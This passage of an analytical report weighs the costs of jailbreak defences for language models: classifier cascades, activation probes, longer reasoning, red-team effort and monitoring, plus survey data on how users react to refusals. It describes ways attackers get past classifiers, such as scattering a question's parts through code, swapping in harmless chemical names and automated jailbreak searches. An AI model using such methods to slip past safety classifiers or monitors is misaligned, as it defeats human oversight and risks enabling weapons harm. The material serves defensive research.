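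The difference could be large for ASGuard on Llama. ASGuard raised refusals of harmless requests by 38 points and cut the attack success rate by 34 points, which is about 1.1 points of added refusals per point of protection. If an attacker who adapted to ASGuard could bring the success rate back up from 8% to 30%, the same added refusals would provide only 12 points of protection, and the ratio would rise to about 3.2.

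## Experiments on safeguard classifiers: computing, delay and false alarms

A safeguard classifier doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't weaken the model's mathematics or reasoning as safety training can. Its drawbacks are that it blocks some harmless requests, uses computing and makes users wait. Anthropic has published the fullest record of these drawbacks in two papers a year apart. Refusals fell from about 44% of traffic with the first prototype to 0.05% with the January 2026 system, and the computing needed also fell sharply.

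### From a list of rules to training examples

The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* are based on a list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes obtaining restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted content includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry.

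A language model without refusal training then writes questions on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other steps translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks. The researchers also describe existing attacks to a model and have it invent new ones. They then train a language model to recognise forbidden content, using all this material mixed with a large pool of ordinary harmless questions.

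When attackers find a new trick, the company can revise the list and generate new examples, which is much quicker than collecting them by hand. The researchers found the permitted part of the list essential for limiting over-refusal. A classifier trained on chemistry only in harmful examples could learn to flag any mention of chemistry, just as refusal training can teach a model to refuse because of a single word.

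### The prototype and its successors

Anthropic tuned its prototype for robustness and accepted a high refusal rate. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected, so checking took a lot of computing. In the bounty programme, 183 active testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours attacking the system for rewards of up to $15,000. No single jailbreak got the system to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a consumer product.

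For a later version covering the same kinds of weapons, the researchers lengthened the permitted list, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. This version refused about 1.74% of traffic, roughly one twenty-fifth of the prototype's rate. It also stopped more of a sample of the testers' attacks than the prototype. The testers had designed those attacks against the prototype, so the comparison probably favors the newer version. Still, most of the prototype's refusals were clearly unnecessary for blocking these attacks.

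The best-known figures come from a third version, which covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the classifiers. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's summary of the work. Since this version covered fewer subjects, its lower refusal rate isn't all due to better methods.

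The third version added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which the researchers calculated from Anthropic's prices rather than measuring it on running machines. Prices depend on the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so 97% of what the classifiers read was input. A service with short questions and long answers would have a different overhead.

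The researchers chose the thresholds by first limiting false positives. For example, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. They then picked the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits, so the number of refusals they would tolerate determined how robust the system could be. They also found that larger classifiers and more training data caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. A company can therefore improve robustness by spending on computing instead of refusing more people.

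### Judging the whole exchange

These early systems had one classifier for the question and another that was given only the answer. To get past the first, attackers scattered the parts of a harmful question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. To get past the second, they had the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless ones, so that the answer looked innocent without the question. Such substitutions are a practical form of the private codes that Glukhov and colleagues analysed.

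Such disguises also hinder the attacker, because they make the model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one disguise and 49% under another. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and then monitors the answer in the context of that question. The researchers compared the systems by counting serious weaknesses, meaning jailbreaks that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one.

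The rate fell by half, but two discoveries is a small number. If the two systems were equally weak and discoveries were independent, the new system would do at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computing because a larger model now had to read the answers.

### A cheap screen before an expensive check

The next system, a cascade, reduced this cost by using two classifiers in sequence. A cheap one examines every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to an expensive one, which decides whether to block them. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of all exchanges, the average cost is

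c₁ + p·c₂.

The cascade's average compute, c₁ + p·c₂, is less than c₂, the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, whenever p is below 1 − c₁/c₂. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was therefore (1/3 + 0.1)·c₂, or 0.43·c₂, and using the second classifier alone would have taken 2.3 times as much. The first classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute.

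The reported saving over the exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4. By the formula, the screen accounts for a factor of 2.3, and newer models and more efficient software account for the other 2.3, or about half the improvement. The paper attributes a factor of three to the updated second classifier alone, so its rounded figures don't fit together exactly.

A cascade also reduces the harm done by false alarms. In the earlier bell-curve example with d = 4, a classifier had to flag 18% of harmless requests to catch 99.9% of harmful ones. That rate would be intolerable if the classifier made the final decision, but a first screen only sends the flagged requests for a second check. This raises the average computing per request from 0.43·c₂ to about 0.51·c₂. However many requests the screen flags, the average can't exceed c₁ + c₂, because p can't exceed 1.

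In a cascade, an attack that gets past the first classifier never reaches the second, so Anthropic set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

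### Probes that read the model's activations

The final system replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the activations of the model it protects. For each token, the probe calculates

score = w·a + b,

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that harmful exchanges get high scores. The model has already computed the activations in order to write its answer, so the probe only has to multiply and add.

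For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Anthropic's researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many. The probe's compute c₁ is thus close to zero, and the cascade uses about p·c₂. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, so the cascade used an average of 0.055·c₂. The previous cascade used 0.43·c₂, about eight times as much, which is consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction the paper reports.

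| System | Computing (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The headline 40-fold reduction in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most of any system in the table. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. If that pair added about 24% to the model's own computing, as the chemical-weapons version did, the new system adds less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the two earlier systems weren't identical.

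The refusal rate rose at the last step, from 0.036% of traffic with the cascade to 0.050% with the final system, or 140 more refusals per million requests. Anthropic measured the 0.050% in December 2025 by running the final system alongside the live product. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false alarm rate was lower.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. One discovery is too few to rank this system above the others with confidence. But testers found eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries to the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the older one. If all four systems were equally weak, a difference at least this large in the newer systems' favour would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

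Anthropic also changed the test for the two cascades. It gave testers sample questions with marking schemes and raised the top reward to $35,000, which should have helped attackers. But it paid less for partial successes, which may have led testers to pursue or report fewer of them.

The probe works well with a separate classifier because the two tend to make different mistakes. The final decision combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. To succeed, an attacker needs an exchange that looks harmless as text and leaves few signs of harm in the model's activations. Anthropic's results suggest that access to those activations can replace much of the computing an outside filter needs, which Ball and colleagues' theorem does not rule out.

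### Who receives the 0.05% of refusals

Anthropic's classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few people ask about these or related subjects. An average over all traffic can hide a high refusal rate among those who do. Suppose one request in 200 comes from someone working in chemistry or biology, and all the refusals are of these requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that 10% of their requests are refused.

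The real distribution is probably less extreme but skewed in the same direction. In the 2025 study, refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though the researchers had set all of them to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Adding subjects to the list would increase refusals, and the broader classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block considerably more.

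Anthropic produced these figures about its own product. It chose the test questions, paid the testers and used its own models to grade the answers. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no separate results from them. The computing savings are easier to trust than the robustness figures because the savings follow largely from the escalation rate and the relative size of the classifiers.

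### Google's probes for cyberattacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests overlap far more. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with language models prompted to classify the same requests. All the classifiers examined only what the user wrote.

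| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests flagged* | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Security discussions over several turns | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| *Attacks missed* | | |
| Direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Requests built up over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% |
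| Requests hidden in a story | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model and did about as well overall, though each did better on some tests. A cascade of the two made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing, the cascade formula implies that it passed about 2% of requests to the language model, if those requests were of typical length. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

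Both classifiers flagged far more than 0.05% of harmless requests and still missed many attacks. The two companies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Google deliberately included a high share of difficult cases in its test sets. The rates also depend on the subject, because dual-use requests are common in computer security, while few legitimate users need help producing nerve agents.

Kramár and colleagues also published the weights they used to choose a threshold. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks, or 25 points of false alarms on security questions that resemble attacks. Because attackers are rare, these weights still give each missed attacker great importance. On the earlier chatbot with 100 million sessions a day and 40 attackers, one point of false alarms disturbs a million sessions and ten points of misses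 let through four attackers, so one missed attacker counts as much as 250,000 disturbed sessions. The weights also mean that security professionals bear more of the false alarms, because a mistaken flag on their work counts for little.

The probe's design caused some large errors. Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens. A simple probe that averaged its score over a whole input missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long inputs, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Using the highest score of any single token solved this problem, but one such probe flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs.

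Training a probe on very long inputs also worked, but took 22 times as much computing. The selected probe achieved similar accuracy after training only on short inputs, so not every method needs the extra computing. Google has since deployed probes based on this research in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn, however, that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

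### Checking before, during and after the answer

Checking a request before the model starts answering delays the first word by the length of the check. A company can avoid some of this delay by letting the model write during the check and withholding the text until the request passes, but this wastes computing if the company blocks the request.

A classifier that checks the complete answer has the most information to work with, but the user can't see anything until the model finishes. The average reply in Anthropic's sample was 607 tokens, so at an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the user would wait about 12 seconds. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so output classifiers have to work while the model is still writing.

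Streaming makes these checks awkward because the company can't take back text that the user has already read. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers took the answers to 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut each blocked answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17%, the visible part was already harmful. During the bounty programme, a software fault let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The result at first looked like a universal jailbreak, although the classifier had worked correctly.

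The classifier also has to score unfinished text. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. If training applies the label of the whole answer to every token, the classifier learns to score the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this by giving more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores as most suspicious, so the harmless opening has little influence.

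A single false alarm cuts off a streamed answer, so longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If each token in a 607-token answer had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, about 0.6% of answers would stop early, 12 times the refusal rate Anthropic reports. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average in the live system, so one odd token can't stop an answer.

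*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports how much computing its system uses but not the delay in seconds. Most users would probably notice no delay, since the probe uses activations the model has already produced. Only the 5.5% of exchanges sent to the second classifier might be delayed. More than 99% of those exchanges then continue without a refusal, so nearly all of this delay falls on users whose exchanges the system allows, though it is a much smaller burden than a refusal.

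### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models offer another way to trade time for safety. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks better when they reason for longer before answering. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with dozens of examples in which the answer was always 42. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of them, the attack's success rate approached zero as the model reasoned longer. Longer reasoning also protected the model from most instructions hidden in web pages.

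This defence doesn't make the model less able, as defences usually do, because longer reasoning generally improves answers to ordinary questions too. But it requires more computing and takes more time. Unlike a cascade, which runs its compute-heavy check only on suspicious exchanges, a higher reasoning setting slows down every answer unless the company can identify the risky ones in advance.

Extra reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it did little when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues had an attacking program rewrite dangerous requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Often it removed the harmful purpose and left a dual-use request, such as a general question about privacy technology, and longer reasoning can't reveal why someone is asking such a question. The researchers attribute the result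 to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, which may have permitted the answers.

o1-preview was also harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. Forty human testers, who didn't know which of five reasoning levels they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried successful prompts from each level on the others. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 21% at the third and 19% at the fifth. The benefit of more reasoning seems to shrink at higher levels, although the levels aren't equal steps in computing.

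Attackers can also make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this to o1-mini, which made other attacks more effective. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview, and a company could watch for answers with unusually little reasoning. Unusually long reasoning was also a warning sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

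*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, provided the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because attackers may be able to extract it, and models that use outside tools while they reason remain exposed.

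*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that longer reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for instance because of adversarial training, and presents supporting experiments on several models and kinds of attack. If this is right, a firm that has used adversarial training gets more protection from each extra second of reasoning than a firm that hasn't. Investing in one safeguard can then raise the return on another, even if each has diminishing returns on its own.

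## Tests of what extra defence buys against determined attackers

A company that accepts more refusals, more computation and longer delays should get a system that takes more effort to break. Testers have measured that effort in hours of expert work, dollars and computation.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading models in cooperation with the companies that make them. It has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse. The first system took ten minutes to break, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as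 long, and required a new jailbreak.

The increase in cost is small. At an assumed $200 an hour, the cost of the expert's time rises from $33 to $1,400, which wouldn't deter a well-funded group. But the skill is scarcer than the money, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert's seven hours.

Xander Davies, who leads the AISI red team that carries out these attacks, attributes the improvement to targeted investment by companies rather than to smarter models (*State of Jailbreaks*, 2025). The best evidence is that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, a 30-fold difference that general ability can't explain. In a public attack contest, differences in ability also explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

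AISI points out that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without blocking useful work. Part of the 30-fold difference could therefore come from biological weapons being such a subject. The same investment might achieve less in cybersecurity, where dual-use requests are common.

Still, a later result suggests that protection against hacking requests has improved too. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That is far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for subjects outside biology, although the models and requests differed.

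Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When an attack is automated, hours of expert work measure only part of the effort, and the number of attempts and the computing they use matter more.

### The price of a search

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak by automated search. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

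These prices assume an attacker with little skill. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). Expert-guided attacks were about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also notes that the dollar figures measure how hard the search is with its own tools and aren't market prices. An attacker who gets a working jailbreak from a friend doesn't have to pay for the search.

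Companies run similar searches to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a 2026 report on that model's safety, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours on processors equivalent to Nvidia's A100 chip. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, or about 0.003 cents per session if spread over a year on a chatbot with 100 million sessions a day. The search doesn't make the chatbot refuse any requests, but the fixes that follow may.

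OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports a gain from improved training. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through falls from 41% to 8.5%. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average instead of 2.4, but a persistent attacker can easily make 12.

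### Counting the attacker's computing

An attack success rate doesn't show how much effort each success took. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026), four small open models all refused 100 harmful requests, for an attack success rate of 0%. The researchers then estimated how likely each model was to give a harmful reply instead of the observed refusal, and the probability was 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21.1% for a Mistral model. When the researchers tried 18 known jailbreaks, each of these three models answered every request harmfully at least once.

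Cryptographers have long rated a system by its work factor, the amount of computing an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. They counted the arithmetic operations used by three kinds of attack, ranging from light to heavy computing, and recorded the average number needed for half of the harmful requests to succeed. The attacker had at most ten tries per request.

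Increasing Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the computation needed for the more demanding attack 20-fold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. The computation needed for the less demanding attack rose only 2.8-fold, and that attack still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten tries. An attacker who can choose will use the less demanding attack, so the 20-fold increase adds little protection.

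Much of that increase may also come from the larger model's size. Running a model takes computing roughly in proportion to its size, so each try against the larger model takes up to 14 times as much even if the model is no harder to fool. The larger model did resist somewhat better, with the compute-heavy attack's success rate within ten tries falling from 99% to 73%.

Further training can undo earlier gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after each stage of its training:

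| Latest stage of training | Operations for 50% success, cheap attack (trillions) | Success within ten tries, cheap attack | Success within ten tries, expensive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text only | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Example answers | 52 | 50% | 31% |
| Comparisons of better and worse answers | 41 | 67% | 52% |
| Rewards for answers a program can check | 26 | 90% | 54% |

The model was most robust after learning from example answers. The last two training stages halved the resources needed for the less demanding attack. A developer who skipped those stages to preserve robustness would lose whatever abilities they add. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the drop in robustness to known weaknesses of the two training methods, so it probably depends on the methods used.

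Even training aimed at safety gave mixed results when Qwen3 4B was compared with a version that had received extra safety training. The medium-cost attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the cheap attack's fell only from 86% to 83%. The expensive attack's rose from 36% to 67%, apparently because the safety training had used very different attacks. The cheap attack's cost varied about fivefold between subjects, with harassment the best protected and cybercrime the worst.

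The experiment covered small open models without separate classifiers, and none of the attacks were tailored to a defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which tailored attacks beat most of 12 published defences that had looked strong in their original tests.

### When both sides spend more

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024) measured how much compute an attacker needs as the defender uses more. They mostly tested classifiers built from language models of 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, on tasks such as detecting spam. Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, one 50-fold increase in size made the attack more successful.

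Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model and added 200 new attacked examples to its training pool. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved, so with this defence the company would need more computing but wouldn't have more false alarms.

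The computing did have diminishing returns. Let D be the computing spent on adversarial training and A the computing an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. The results on spam roughly follow

A = k·Dˢ,

where k and s are constants for each model size. For every size tested, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would raise A by only 41%, and making the attack ten times as expensive would take 100 times as much training. If both sides doubled their spending, the attack success rate would rise.

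That gives the attacker an advantage in growth, but it doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute overall. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment needs more compute for each message. Against thousands of separate attacks, the defender could use less compute than all the attackers together, even with s well below 1. A universal jailbreak removes the defender's advantage, because the attacker has to find it only once.

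Larger models needed more computing to train, but they also took more computing to attack than smaller models, even when both were trained with the same amount. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually take less computing than attack. Larger models were also better at resisting attacks somewhat different from those in their training, although no model reliably resisted a very different kind.

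The study supports the claim that costs rise when a given model is adversarially trained. It doesn't show this for a company's whole set of safeguards, because the researchers left combinations of defences to later work. They did test one separate filter, which flags improbable strings of text, but one of their attacks got past it on a random sample of examples. More efficient ways of generating the training attacks might raise s.

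### What a jailbroken model can still do

A successful jailbreak may still make the model's answers less accurate, as the disguises used against Anthropic's classifiers did. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of their normal score five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks. They used five sets of harmless science questions, mainly in biology, as a substitute for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a serious attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5, on average, on all five question sets.

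This hidden benefit of partial robustness therefore shrinks as models improve. Attackers who get past the safeguards keep 92.3% of Opus 4.6's ability but only 66.9% of Haiku 4.5's, and Opus 4.6 is more capable to begin with. So a company that keeps its attack success rate constant from one model to the next may still be allowing more harm.

The tax remains larger on long tasks. Across the five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test where the model had to carry out a task itself, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors may add up over a long task, though they didn't test this. If a task has five steps and a jailbreak makes success at each 7.7% less likely, the chance of completing all five falls by 33%.

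Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss of ability is a poor guide to the attacks that matter most. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92% to 100% of a small set of forbidden biology requests past the classifiers on three models, and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. Some complicated disguises also got past the classifiers more than half the time, but reduced ability by about a third. Versions of Boundary Point Jailbreaking that were better at evading the classifier caused no greater loss. Zhu and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release. They tested only Claude models, though they expect the trend to hold for others.

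### Delay, monitoring and bans

A safeguard that only slows attackers still has some value. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so a dangerous ability that only one leading model has today will probably appear in others later. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and others can prepare before the ability becomes cheap and widespread.

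Monitoring can make slowing an attacker much more valuable, because a longer search gives the company more chances to notice it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability q of triggering a flag that ends in a ban. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / (p + q(1 − p)).

In the earlier example of S-shaped returns, each improvement made a disguise ten times less likely to work, and the attacker had 10,000 tries. The table below compares that attacker with one whom the company bans after the first flag, assuming it flags 2% of failed attempts.

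| Tenfold improvements | Chance of success with 10,000 tries and no monitoring | Chance of success before a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 100% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.995% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 63% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 0.05% |

With monitoring, the second and third improvements in robustness remove most of the risk. Even with a monitor that misses 98% of failed attempts, a company might need only three improvements to see a large benefit, instead of five. Monitoring and robustness make each other more effective, since the same monitor catches few attackers if most attempts succeed.

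Bans are rarely so strict. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, an honest person who sends 2,000 requests a year is falsely flagged once a year on average, so a company that banned people after one flag would lose many legitimate customers. If it tolerates several flags, or if banned users can open new accounts, the attacker gets more chances. An attacker who is allowed 20 flags in total has a 62% chance of success after three improvements and 9.5% after four.

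A milder response than a ban can reduce the harm to honest users. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This confines the extra refusals to a small group, though that group may well include security researchers whose work looks suspicious.

Monitoring works best against attackers who have to search for a jailbreak on the company's own service. In a test that The Indian Express describes, AISI's team sent thousands of automated prompts before a model gave in, and a company watching for misuse could notice that volume. An attacker can avoid this detection by developing attacks on another model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a small open model and tried them on a larger one, 15% of the requests succeeded, and more computing did not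 raise that figure. Someone who obtains a finished universal jailbreak may succeed on the first attempt, without any earlier failures for the company to notice. Monitoring then helps only if the company detects the successful exchange itself, or if the task takes long enough for a later ban to interrupt it.

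## What refusals cost with users

The economic claim assumes that consumers accept a certain level of refusals and switch to a competitor when a company exceeds it. Researchers have mostly studied how much people dislike a refusal, or whether they continue the conversation after one. Neither measure shows how many customers a company loses.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier separates ethical refusals, where the model objects to the request, from technical ones, where the model lacks an ability or information, such as today's gold price.

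| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%. After adjusting for the models and the length of their answers, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

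Voters were slightly more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% of the votes on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won. The voters had written the prompts themselves, and people who ask for something harmful usually want to get it.

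Each ethical refusal carried a penalty of 37 points in win rate, but these refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers, so they lowered the average win rate by only about one point. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its latest classifiers, the same penalty would lower the average by 0.02 points. If users' votes were all that mattered, a company could add far more safeguards with refusal rates that low.

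AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, are more lenient towards refusals. On the same comparisons, ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B. These models also declare fewer ties, which raises all the win rates, but for every 100 losses, ethical refusals still had 62 wins with GPT-4o and 46 with Llama, compared with 16 with human voters. A company that trains its models on such judgements may unknowingly make them refuse more often than its customers want.

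### Softer ways to refuse

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the style of a refusal matters. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight answers. Participants acted out an assigned motive. For example, a question about how companies prevent network intrusions came either from an IT specialist protecting an employer or from someone planning a break-in.

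The participants then saw one of five kinds of answer. A direct refusal only declines, an explained refusal adds a reason, and a redirection offers related information instead. A partial answer discusses the subject in general terms, leaves out usable detail and doesn't mention that anything is missing. The fifth kind is a full answer. These are the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, calculated from the published regression:

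| Kind of answer | Frustration | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Explained refusal | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Direct refusal | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

An explanation removed about a fifth of the frustration that a direct refusal added, and a partial answer removed about three-fifths. An earlier study by Wester and colleagues, with about 105 participants, also found that brief refusals without a reason were the most frustrating. Participants generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else. In Pasch's votes, longer ethical refusals also won more often than shorter ones, although the two may have been responses to different kinds of prompts.

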